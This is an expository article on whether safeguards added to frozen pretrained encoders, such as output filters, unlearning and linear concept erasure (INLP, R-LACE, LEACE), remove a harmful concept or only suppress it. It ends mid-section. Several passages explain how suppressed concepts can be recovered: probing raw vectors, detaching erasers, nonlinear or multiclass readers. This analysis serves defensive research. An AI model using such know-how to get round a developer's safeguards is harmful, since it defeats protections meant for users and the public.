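# Whether safeguards added to a frozen pretrained model can remove a harmful concept

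## The frozen encoder and the argument against adding safety afterwards

An encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into one or more lists of numbers called vectors. These vectors are the encoder's representation of the input, and the rest of the system works from them instead of the original input. Pretraining is the long first round of training, usually on huge, loosely sorted collections of data from the web. During pretraining, the encoder learns to give inputs of the same kind similar vectors, so the vectors for pictures of dogs end up near each other.

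Representations also encode information that nobody intended them to. The vector for a job application may reveal the applicant's gender, and a language model's internal vectors may encode hazardous biological knowledge. Researchers use "concept" for a property of inputs, a body of knowledge or an ability. When developers want a model to lack a concept it already has, they usually add a downstream safeguard, which is any measure applied after pretraining, such as an output filter, a transformation of the vectors or further training. Researchers disagree over whether such measures remove the concept or only suppress it. A suppressed concept no longer shows in the model's behaviour, but somebody can restore it with little effort. A concept has been removed only if restoring it would take about as much effort as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it.

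### Why builders leave the encoder frozen

An encoder is a function f that maps an input x to z = f(x). The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) pairs it with a decoder g, which maps z back to an approximation of the input, x′ = g(z), and trains the decoder while the encoder stays frozen. Frozen means that the weights, the numbers set by pretraining, no longer change. *DinoDental* (2026), a benchmark for dental images, compares three options on a single encoder: keeping it frozen and training only a small module on top, fine-tuning all the weights, or using LoRA, which keeps the original weights and adds small trainable matrices among them. LoRA is hard to classify as either frozen or changed because it alters the encoder's output vectors, but anyone who can detach the added matrices can recover the original encoder.

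The most obvious reason to freeze a pretrained encoder is the cost of retraining it. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining Meta's 7-billion-parameter image encoder took 61,440 hours on H100 chips, about seven years on a single chip, and that the whole project took roughly 9 million chip-hours. A hospital will not repeat that to remove one concept. It seldom needs to retrain the encoder for its own task either. DINOv3, for example, set records on 12 of 15 satellite-image tasks with its encoder frozen. A fixed encoder also lets many tasks share one pass over an image, which saves computation and means that changing the encoder for one task would disturb all the others.

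Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, note that practitioners often have to use pretrained vectors as they are because the provider grants only limited access through its API. They therefore inherit whatever the vectors encode. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the example of a résumé-screening system whose owner does not want gender to influence the decision but cannot control whether the vectors encode it.

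### An image encoder and violent pictures

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that learned to match more than 400 million pictures with their captions. Nobody trained it to spot violence. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, tested whether its vectors would separate inappropriate images, violent ones included, from others all the same. They took pictures that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good, and left CLIP's weights alone. All they trained was a pair of vectors, one for each pole. A new image x gets the label of whichever vector z lies closer to it in angle, that is, whichever gives the larger value of

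sim(x, z) = f(x)·z / (‖f(x)‖ ‖z‖).

Since ‖f(x)‖ is the same in both comparisons, the rule depends only on which side of a flat boundary the image's vector falls. The best version, Q16, labelled 96.3% of images correctly in cross-validation, and about 60 labelled pictures were enough to pass 90%. An older network, pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet collection, reached 78.4% with one trained layer on top. Sixty pictures are very few for learning what a harmful scene looks like, so CLIP's vectors must already have contained most of the distinction.

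The test was fairly easy, because Schramowski and colleagues set aside the images with middling ratings and kept 962 bad and 712 good ones. "Bad" included inequality and degradation as well as harm. On a broader set of about 10,000 images, *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) measured Q16 on violence alone and reported an F1 score of 0.648, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. GPT-4V, a far larger model, got 0.738. Some of the errors may come from the labels, since the human annotators agreed only moderately about what was unsafe. Q16 is still used, and *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) relies on it to count violent images from text-to-image models. The vectors represent violence well enough to be useful, but with many errors on borderline images.

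### Probes, and why readable does not mean used

Q16 closely resembles a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on representations to test whether a concept is readable from them. A linear probe takes a vector h and computes softmax(Wh + b), which gives a probability for each label. Training adjusts only W and b. If the probe does well on inputs it has not seen, the concept is linearly readable from h.

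*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses, so a model may encode a concept without using it. For example, an image encoder might separate violent from harmless pictures along a direction that a dog-breed classifier on top of it ignores. Testing whether a model uses a concept requires intervening on its representations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the method of Elazar and colleagues, who found the direction a probe relied on, deleted it from the vectors and measured how much the model's performance changed.

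A probe's accuracy can also overstate how much structure a representation has, because an expressive enough probe may succeed through its own capacity even when the vectors have little structure. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls this the attribution problem. Researchers can check for it with a control task, in which they give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those too. If it does, its success on the real labels is little evidence of structure in the representation.

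A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because the vectors may encode the concept nonlinearly, in a way that a linear probe would miss and a larger classifier would find. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) observes that researchers often take a probe's poor performance to mean that the property is absent.

### Three senses of having a concept

"The model has the concept of violence" can mean that it recognises violence, that it holds facts about violence, or that it can produce violent material. CLIP's image encoder has the concept only in the first sense. It places a photograph of a stabbing away from one of a picnic, but it cannot answer questions about violence or generate images. Probes are best at detecting recognition. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes finding the concept *cat* in a network from finding the proposition that the cat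 sat on the mat, and ordinary probing finds concepts much more readily than propositions.

Even within one model, the ability to understand images can differ from the ability to generate them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, tested nine models that do both and found a persistent gap. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) documents models that can draw something, such as a Harry Potter film poster, but fail to express the same knowledge when a user asks in text. The models' design may partly explain this. According to *What Generation Knows* (2026), many of these systems use a language-aligned encoder such as CLIP for understanding and a different kind of encoder for generation. Showing that a model no longer draws violent scenes therefore does not show that it fails to recognise them, and the reverse is also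 true.

Still, an encoder built for recognition can help produce images. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) shows that a decoder trained on vectors from frozen recognition encoders can rebuild the original images at least as well as a standard image-generation system's own autoencoder. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) attributes this to low-level detail already present in the frozen encoders. The implications for safety are limited because the decoder worked from one vector per image patch, far more than the single summary vector Q16 needs. The decoder was also trained on its own set of images, so some of the ability to produce images came from the decoder.

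### The argument

The case against adding safety afterwards runs as follows.

1. The representation carries the concept.
2. A safeguard on top leaves the encoder unchanged.
3. Anyone who can reach the representation before the safeguard can use the concept.

Therefore the safeguard limits use of the concept but removes nothing.

The conclusion that the safeguard "removes nothing" follows from premises 1 and 2 alone. Premise 3 is needed to show why this matters, since a concept that nobody can reach does no harm. Suppose a company runs CLIP behind a filter that blocks violent pictures. Anyone with CLIP's vectors can train their own classifier on a few dozen examples and sort violent pictures from harmless ones, whatever the company's filter does. Premise 1 therefore requires only that the concept be readable from the vectors, whether or not the company's own system ever used it.

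"Use" in premise 3 has to match "carries" in premise 1, though, and people who rely on the argument can easily switch between senses. If the vectors support recognition, premise 3 implies only that an outsider can use them for recognition. Producing violent images also requires a decoder and training data, and how much easier the encoder makes this is an empirical question.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, proved something close to this argument for language models. The last step in such a model multiplies the hidden vector R by a matrix W, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores. Now let some sensitive information S lie along a direction v in the hidden space, and choose W so that moving R along v raises every score equally. The output no longer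 depends on S at all, while R holds it as plainly as before. The theorem bounds both sides, measured in mutual information (how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another):

- what the output reveals about S, given the prompt and the text so far, is at most ε² Var(μ_S);
- what the hidden vector reveals about S is at least ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²).

Here μ_S is the average position along v for a given S, and τ² is the variance of the noise around that average. The entropy power N(μ_S) measures how widely the averages spread, and ε measures how far W is from raising all scores equally along v. A developer can bring ε to zero without changing the second bound, because ε depends on the final matrix and the second bound depends on the layers beneath it.

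The theorem proves that this can happen if the noise is Gaussian, but not that any given safeguard works this way. For a yes-or-no concept such as violence, the second bound is uninformative because a variable with two values has zero entropy power, though the reasoning about v still holds. Reisizadeh and colleagues also studied real models after unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain material. They trained a small text-generating reader on each layer and recovered substantial sensitive information that no longer appeared in the models' outputs. This stronger reader recovered a large amount of information even after an unlearning method that had withstood linear probes.

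### Which premise each measure disputes

Developers who filter outputs or transform vectors dispute premise 3. They can accept that the encoder is unchanged, and they rely on nobody bypassing the safeguard. *Position* (2026), a paper on the loose use of the term "machine unlearning", classes measures as system control if they act only while the model runs, because the learned information stays in the weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) similarly classes output filters as suppression.

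Premise 2 is false of fine-tuning and unlearning, because they change the weights. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) does this in the running example, retraining CLIP's encoder so that harmful visual cues fade from generated pictures while the main scene stays. But a changed encoder may still carry the concept, and the argument would still work with a weaker premise 2, that the safeguard leaves the concept in the encoder. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and found that most had changed the final decision but kept the relevant features inside the network. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that a test of outputs alone would confuse. The output for a feature can become small while the feature stays readable, whether or not its contribution inside the network weakens.

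Data filtering, which leaves material out of pretraining, is the most direct way to deny premise 1, because if the encoder never learned the concept, there is nothing to guard. But Bogen and colleagues warn that models generalise, so a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still get a model that draws something very like him.

### Three levels of access

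How much premise 3 matters depends on what an outsider can access. Someone who sees only the final output, either a picture or a message that the service has blocked one, has the least information to work with. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews evidence that a language model's internal vectors contain far more information than its output. Users with only this access can still search for inputs that get past the filter, but a safeguard can withstand persistent or lucky attempts without removing the concept from the model.

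A customer who receives only transformed vectors is better placed. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* describes a distributor who wants to share representations without revealing a concept such as the gender of the people behind the data. The concept A shapes the original vector X, and the distributor shares only Z, which is computed from X. Processing cannot add information about A that X lacked, so I(Z;A) ≤ I(X;A). If the distributor reduces I(Z;A) to zero, no method can recover the concept from Z, although the distributor still has X.

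Anyone who has the weights is in the distributor's position. They can run the encoder on any picture and take the vector before the safeguard acts on it. This includes everyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Outsiders can use a closed-weight model only through the provider's service, so what they can do depends on what the service returns. If it sells raw vectors, customers cannot alter the encoder, but they can train any reader they want on the vectors, and premise 3 is true of them too. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ran some of their experiments on vectors from GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI never released.

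## Removing a concept from the vectors with a linear transformation

A distributor who wants to share vectors without a certain concept needs a function r that removes the concept from each vector x and keeps as much else as possible. Researchers call this concept erasure. The best-understood methods use an affine function, r(x) = Px + b, which multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix P and adds a fixed vector b. Fitting one requires only vectors labeled for the concept, and the mathematics is simple enough to prove which readers the result protects against, namely linear ones.

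### Linear guardedness

Let X be the encoder's vector for a randomly chosen input, and let C be 1 if the input has the concept (for example, if it is a violent picture) and 0 otherwise. A linear reader computes a score wᵀX + a, and whoever trains it chooses w and a to make some average loss small. A reader is constant if w is zero, because it then gives every input the same score. X linearly guards C if, for every convex loss, no linear reader has a lower expected loss than the best constant reader. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never more than the average of their two losses. The usual losses for training linear classifiers are convex.

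Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that X linearly guards C exactly when the two classes have the same mean vector.

Suppose first that the two classes have the same mean vector. If the loss is convex, replacing every score in a class with that class's average score never raises the expected loss, by Jensen's inequality. Because the score is linear, a class's average score is the score of its mean vector. Both classes therefore have the same average score, and the reader can do no better than one that gives every vector the same score.

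For the converse, take the logistic loss and start from the best constant reader, which gives every input the probability p = P(C = 1). At w = 0 the slope of the expected loss with respect to w is E[(p − C)X], which equals −Cov(X, C). If the covariance were not zero, a small step in w would lower the loss and the reader would beat the constant. So guardedness forces the covariance to zero, and since

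Cov(X, C) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means, zero covariance and equal means are the same condition.

The LEACE theorem applies only to convex losses, so it does not cover accuracy. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) had defined a concept as guarded when no linear classifier can predict it more accurately than by always guessing the more common class. Equal means do not ensure this. For example, two equally common classes could lie on a line, with every member of class A at 0, 90% of class B at −1 and the other 10% at 9. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression learns nothing, yet a cut-off at −0.5 classifies 95% of the points correctly. Finding that cut-off would take a method other than the usual training, but its existence means that the protection from "all linear classifiers" described in the LEACE paper's abstract is slightly broader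 than what the theorem proves.

### From one direction to a hundred, and back to one

Linear erasure began with word vectors. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues took differences such as *he* minus *she*, found the main direction among them and subtracted each word's component along it. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that gender information remained after this subtraction. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues tested the 2016 method with one to ten directions and found that it did not significantly change how well a linear classifier could tell male-associated words from female-associated ones. The direction computed from a few hand-picked word pairs does not necessarily match the difference between the two classes' mean vectors.

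*Null It Out* introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions from data instead. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the component along the classifier's direction w from every vector, and repeats on what is left until no linear classifier can predict the concept. Each round multiplies the vectors by I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw). On word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%. Ravfogel and colleagues also described how to use the projection as a downstream safeguard in a trained network, by placing it on top of the encoder and retraining only the last layer, with everything else frozen.

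Each round of INLP removes a dimension, and it can take dozens of rounds. In their 2022 paper, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore posed erasure as a game between two players. One picks the linear reader that best predicts the concept from the projected vectors. The other picks a projection that deletes at most k dimensions and makes that best reader do as badly as possible. The set of projection matrices is hard to search, so their method, R-LACE, searches a larger convex set that contains them and alternates small steps for the two players. They tested both methods on short biographies, using vectors from a frozen BERT, a text encoder, and tried to delete gender while keeping profession.

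| Vectors | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction deleted | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions deleted | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction deleted | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Always guessing the commonest label | 53.5% | 30.0% |

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) also found, more simply, that removing one direction is enough if it is the right one. They deleted the component along μ₁ − μ₀ and got linear guarding comparable to that of 35 rounds of INLP, with less disturbance to the rest of the space. By the equivalence theorem, this must work at least on the data used to compute the means, because deleting that component makes the two means equal.

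### Deriving LEACE

Many affine functions make the class means equal, including the one that sends every vector to zero. Of these, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) moves the vectors least, and it can be computed from a formula without a training loop.

An affine function Px + b changes the covariance with the concept from Cov(X, C) to P Cov(X, C). For a yes-or-no concept, guardedness then requires only that Pv = 0, where v is the difference between the class means. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections, which move each point to the nearest point in a chosen subspace. Belrose and colleagues noticed that the condition Pv = 0 does not determine this subspace, so an eraser can use a better one.

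Let μ be the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of X. The function has three steps.

1. Whiten. Compute y = W(x − μ), with W = Σ^(−1/2). The coordinates of y are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. The concept direction v becomes Wv.
2. Project. Let u be Wv scaled to length 1, and replace y by y − u(uᵀy). This deletes the only coordinate that is correlated with the concept.
3. Undo the whitening. Multiply by W⁻¹ and add μ back.

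Put together, with Q = uuᵀ as the projection onto u,

r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ).

If the vectors have zero variance in some directions, Σ has no inverse, so the transformation uses a pseudoinverse instead. For a concept with more than two values, Q projects onto the space spanned by all the whitened concept directions.

Whitening makes the deletion as small as possible. In the original coordinates, the component along v may be correlated with other components that carry no linear information about the concept, and an eraser could use those to rebuild part of what it deletes. An orthogonal projection deletes that part without rebuilding it. After whitening, the coordinate along u is uncorrelated with every other coordinate, so they can't be used to rebuild any of it, and deleting all of it removes no more than necessary.

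For two classes, *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (2026) writes the matrix as P = I − vqᵀ, where q = Σ⁻¹v / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which is easier to compute with. The matrix moves each vector only along v, and q determines how far. If the vectors have mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, then q points along v and LEACE simply subtracts each vector's component along v. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that a common way of steering generative models, subtracting a concept's direction from their internal vectors while they run, is LEACE under these conditions, which real vectors seldom meet.

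"Least" means that, among all affine functions that achieve guardedness, r minimizes E‖r(X) − X‖², the average squared distance between a vector and its replacement. The same function is also optimal if the developer weights some coordinates more heavily or measures distance with any other inner product. But a small average change in the vectors does not ensure that the model will still perform well on every other task. *Hidden not Deleted* points out that preserving an unrelated task was never one of LEACE's assumptions.

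### A worked example in two dimensions

Take two equally common classes with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so that the overall mean is zero, and let the total covariance be

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so it carries no linear information about the concept, but it is correlated with the first coordinate.

The class means differ along v = (1, 0); only its direction matters. The inverse of Σ is ⅓[[2, −1], [−1, 2]], so Σ⁻¹v = (2/3, −1/3) and vᵀΣ⁻¹v = 2/3. Dividing gives q = (1, −1/2), and

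P = I − vqᵀ = [[0, 1/2], [0, 1]].

LEACE therefore maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂). Both class means go to (0, 0), as they should. The second coordinate never changes, and the expected squared change in the first is

E[(x₁ − x₂/2)²] = 2 − 1 + 1/2 = 1.5.

Simply deleting x₁, as the orthogonal projection does, costs E[x₁²] = 2.

The new first coordinate cannot contain any x₁, because that would bring back covariance with the concept, so it has to be a multiple a·x₂. The mean squared change is then 2 − 2a + 2a², which reaches its minimum of 1.5 at a = 1/2. LEACE therefore replaces x₁ with the best linear guess of x₁ from x₂.

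The example also shows why INLP removes so many dimensions. The linear reader with the smallest squared error uses the direction Σ⁻¹v, which here is (2, −1), not (1, 0). Deleting that direction moves the class means to (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4). They still differ, so INLP needs a second round. The vectors have only two dimensions, so that round deletes everything, for a mean squared change of 4.

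An eraser that uses each input's label can do better than LEACE, and Belrose and colleagues also derive this version. In the example, it subtracts each class's own mean, which changes the vectors by only 1. It is of little use as a safeguard on new inputs, because someone would first have to detect the concept in each one.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem applies to linear readers. LEACE makes the class means equal, but *MANCE* (2026) notes that the classes may still differ in how their vectors spread around the mean, and a nonlinear reader can detect that difference.

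The eraser also makes the means exactly equal only on the data used to fit it. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LEACE on other data. They fitted it to vectors from four frozen image encoders, including CLIP, to erase facial attributes in a large collection of celebrity photographs, with different people in the fitting, reader-training and test sets. They measured AUROC, the chance that a reader scores a random picture with the attribute above a random picture without it, so 0.5 is guessing. On the fitting data, linear readers always scored exactly 0.5. On new people, they scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on average, depending on the encoder, while small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903. Linear readers did better than guessing on new people because the mean difference, in 768 dimensions, is estimated from a finite sample, and their advantage shrinks as the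 sample grows. The 0.5 on the fitting data follows from the algebra, so checking an eraser on that data doesn't show how well it works on new inputs.

Guardedness is also defined over the whole population, so it can fail inside a subgroup. *Null It Out* warned that gender may be unreadable across all professions together and still readable among nurses. He and colleagues proved that in many cases this is unavoidable. Their example is a hospital that shares vectors of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. If the erased vectors still separate collapsed lungs from healthy ones linearly, the images with a tube should have a different average because more of them show a collapsed lung. LEACE makes the averages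 equal, so within at least one diagnosis the tube images must be shifted in the opposite direction, and a linear reader given the diagnosis can use that shift to detect the tube. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the released vectors themselves, so that the guarantee held exactly, such a reader still reached 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses. A variant that equalises the means inside each diagnosis reduced this to 0.502 and 0.483, but it gives up the guarantee for the whole population.

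The same weakness appears in a practical task with the biographies. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the frozen BERT vectors and measured how much more often a profession classifier correctly identified the professions of one gender than of the other. Erasure cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, although gender was still linearly guarded overall.

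The eraser also requires that the people it is meant to stop see only r(x), never x, and that the encoder not change after the developer fits r. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) explains that further training of the encoder can move the private information into directions that the old projection does not touch, and addresses this by refitting the projection every five epochs. Freezing the encoder avoids this problem, although it also leaves the concept in the encoder.

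### Erasure at every layer

Each layer of a language model produces its own vectors. If a developer erases a concept from one layer, linear readers of that layer fail, but later layers are nonlinear and may turn leftover information back into a linearly readable form. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Because each edit changes what later layers receive, they fitted the erasers in order from the first layer to the last, passing the erased vectors on before fitting the next eraser.

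INLP would have been too destructive for this. To erase part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from a single layer of BERT, it deleted 360 dimensions over 20 rounds and still left the concept partly readable. LEACE needed to delete only 17. But LEACE is not an orthogonal projection, so it can lengthen vectors. At certain layers of some models, the vectors kept growing until the output was no longer a number. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing in just enough of the orthogonal projection to stop the growth. The mixture still erases the concept because both matrices send the concept direction to zero.

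They then scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven LLaMA and Pythia models with 160 million to 30 billion parameters, and measured how well the models still predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). They compared the results with those from deleting the same number of random directions, from an orthogonal method called SAL, and from a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

| Model | Untouched | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
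|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Deleting random directions had almost no effect, so the damage came from losing part-of-speech information. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on this information in its linear form. SAL did more damage than LEACE in all seven models, which supports the claim that LEACE changes the vectors less. Still, three of the four Pythia models ended up worse than a predictor that ignores context. Removing a narrower concept might do less harm, since part of speech matters to nearly every word. Belrose and colleagues measured only prediction, and they ask for tests on narrower concepts that also look at how a model's behaviour changes.

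In a small test reported in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment at each of BERT's 12 layers, and measured how much closer together this brought pairs of inputs that differed only in the concept. In the four layers for which Billa gives figures, the distance shrank by at most about a tenth, compared with less than a hundredth for random erasure. The effect was specific to the concept in 8 of 11 checks. The one direction erased at each layer evidently carried some information about negation, but most of the difference between a sentence and its negation remained.

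### The encoder underneath

A system with an eraser computes r(f(input)), where f is the encoder and r is the eraser. Fitting r requires the encoder's outputs but doesn't change its weights. In the worked example, r maps both (5, 1) and (−3, 1) to (0.5, 1), so someone who sees only the result can't tell which vector it came from. But anyone who has the encoder and the original picture can run f again and recover the first coordinate. Concept scrubbing can also be bypassed. It produces one matrix and one offset for each layer, and the model behaves as it did before as soon as someone stops applying them.

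Recomputing a vector requires the original input as well as the encoder. In the hospital example, the encoder may be public, but the recipients do not have the X-rays, so they cannot recompute the patients' vectors. Erasure can therefore protect particular records even when everyone can download the encoder. It does not stop someone from using the encoder to recognise a concept, because that person can supply their own inputs, like the outsider who trains a violence classifier on CLIP's vectors.

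Gaintseva and colleagues point out that a developer can merge an affine edit into the model's own weight matrices, where it adds no computation. This makes the eraser harder to detach, because someone who receives only the merged weights cannot simply skip it. However, they still have all the layers below the eraser, which are unchanged. If the developer has already published the original encoder, copies of the unmerged weights also remain available.

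## What complete erasure costs

Suppose an encoder produces only four vectors, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), all equally likely, and the concept is "the two signs agree". The vectors with the concept, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), average to (0, 0), and so do the two without it. LEACE, the linear eraser that equalises the class means, therefore leaves every vector unchanged. Yet the product x₁x₂ is 1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ, so multiplying the coordinates still reveals the concept without error.

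A neural network can do the same with two hidden units, one computing max(0, x₁ + x₂) and the other max(0, −x₁ − x₂). Their sum is |x₁ + x₂|, which is 2 if the signs agree and 0 if they differ. Erased vectors usually go to a network with far more units, either a separate classifier or the later layers of the same model. A guarantee that covers only linear readers is therefore little evidence about what such a network can find.

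### A linear model on top can also leak the concept

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) showed that even a linear classifier can bring back an erased concept if it has more than two classes. The paper studied log-linear models, which compute a linear score for each class and turn the scores into probabilities with softmax. Earlier work had assumed that if no log-linear model can predict gender from the erased vectors, then a log-linear model that predicts something else, such as profession, will produce labels that carry no information about gender.

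The four points are a counterexample. A model with four classes can have the weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). The point (1, 1) then gets the scores 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so for large α softmax gives nearly all the probability to the first class. Each of the other points gets its own class in the same way. The predicted class alone therefore identifies the point, and the signs agree only in the first and third classes. No single score reveals this, but picking the largest of four scores is a nonlinear step. The general theorem is that if linear boundaries can cut the data into regions that each contain only one value of the concept, some multiclass model produces labels that reveal the concept almost completely.

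Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the labels from a two-class classifier reveal no more about a yes-or-no concept than a reader of the same kind could already get from the vectors. However, the readers in this theorem round their output to one of two fixed probabilities, so the guarantee depends on their accuracy, which equal means do not limit. On the four points, a cut-off at x₁ + x₂ = 1 classifies three of the four correctly, so its labels leak information about the concept to that extent.

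In a further test on the biographies, R-LACE removed gender from frozen BERT representations. A search for the most revealing labels then found softmax classifiers with only four to eight classes that recovered gender perfectly. The labels were optimised to reveal gender and had nothing to do with professions. In the two-class experiments, ordinary profession classifiers leaked much less than classifiers built to leak. The result matters most when somebody can choose the classifier, or when further training rewards a later layer for using the concept. It also undermines the argument that a language model's last layer cannot recover an erased concept because it is linear, since that layer feeds a softmax over the whole vocabulary.

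### Zero mutual information

To protect against every reader, a developer needs a definition that does not mention any particular kind. Information theory supplies one. The entropy H(A) of a concept A is the uncertainty about it, measured in bits, and an evenly split yes-or-no concept has an entropy of 1 bit. H(A|Z) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after someone sees the vector Z. The difference is the mutual information,

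I(Z;A) = H(A) − H(A|Z).

On the four points the mutual information between vector and concept is the full 1 bit, although logistic regression learns nothing from them.

An eraser that turns X into Z achieves perfect erasure if I(Z;A) = 0, which means that Z has the same distribution whatever the value of A. No processing of Z can then recover information about A, so a reader who sees only Z can do no better than guess A. Perfect erasure is easy on its own but difficult to achieve while keeping the other information in X. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out that an eraser can make all vectors identical or replace them with random ones, but either method destroys that other information too.

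### How much can survive

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives an upper limit on what a perfect eraser can keep:

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A).

The information that Z retains about the original vector is at most the uncertainty about that vector once someone knows the concept. The paper makes five assumptions:

- the eraser sees X but not the concept label;
- X and Z each have finitely many possible values;
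- A has finitely many values;
- no possible vector belongs to two different values of A;
- there are more possible vectors than values of A.

The proof uses an identity that holds for any three random variables,

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A) − I(Z;A|X).

The first term on the right is zero because the erasure is perfect. The last term is zero because the eraser computes Z from X alone, so Z adds no information about A once X is known. This leaves I(Z;X|A), which cannot exceed H(X|A). The two are equal when Z and the concept label A together determine X.

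Each vector X has only one value of the concept A, so H(X|A) = H(X) − H(A). The unavoidable loss is therefore the entropy of the concept, which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no concept.

Suppose there are eight equally likely pictures, one for each combination of violent or harmless, day or night, and indoors or outdoors. Identifying a picture takes 3 bits. Knowing whether it is violent leaves four equally likely pictures, so H(X|A) is 2 bits, and a perfect eraser can keep at most 2 of the 3 bits. An eraser that outputs only the time of day and the place keeps exactly 2.

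But the bound only counts bits, so two erasers can meet it even if one of them makes the vectors useless for their task. Suppose another eraser outputs the correct time and place for harmless pictures and the opposite of both for violent ones. All four combinations are equally likely in either group, so the output hides violence perfectly. It also keeps 2 bits, because anyone who learned whether the picture was violent could undo the reversal. Yet nobody can tell day from night from the output alone.

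A developer who keeps more than H(X|A) must leak at least the excess. With the eight pictures, keeping 2.5 bits reveals at least half a bit about violence.

The limit is harder to reach when the groups are uneven. If six of the eight pictures are violent and two are harmless, H(X|A) is about 2.19 bits. An eraser that always gives the same output for the same picture can preserve at most 1 bit, because the two harmless pictures produce at most two different outputs and the violent ones must produce those same outputs in the same proportions. An eraser that uses randomness can preserve the full 2.19 bits. It gives each violent picture its own number from one to six, and for each harmless picture it draws at random from three of those numbers, with no overlap between the two sets. All six numbers are then equally likely in both groups, and the number and the label together identify the picture.

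*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* builds an eraser on this principle of matching the groups' distributions, adding random draws when the distributions differ. In tests on synthetic vectors, it removed the concept completely, but it reached the limit only when the two groups had matching distributions. The guarantee of zero leakage depends on knowing the distributions. For real vectors, the developer must first estimate how likely each vector is in each group, which is difficult with thousands of coordinates. On vectors of 3,072 numbers from an OpenAI text encoder, the method leaked less about religion than its competitors and kept about as much other information as the nonlinear ones.

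### Obliviator and the cost in practice

One older kind of nonlinear eraser computes nonlinear features of the vectors, such as products of their coordinates, and erases the concept linearly from those features. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, object that this stops only readers that are linear in the same features. A reader that combines the features nonlinearly may still recover the concept, as multiplication did on the four points.

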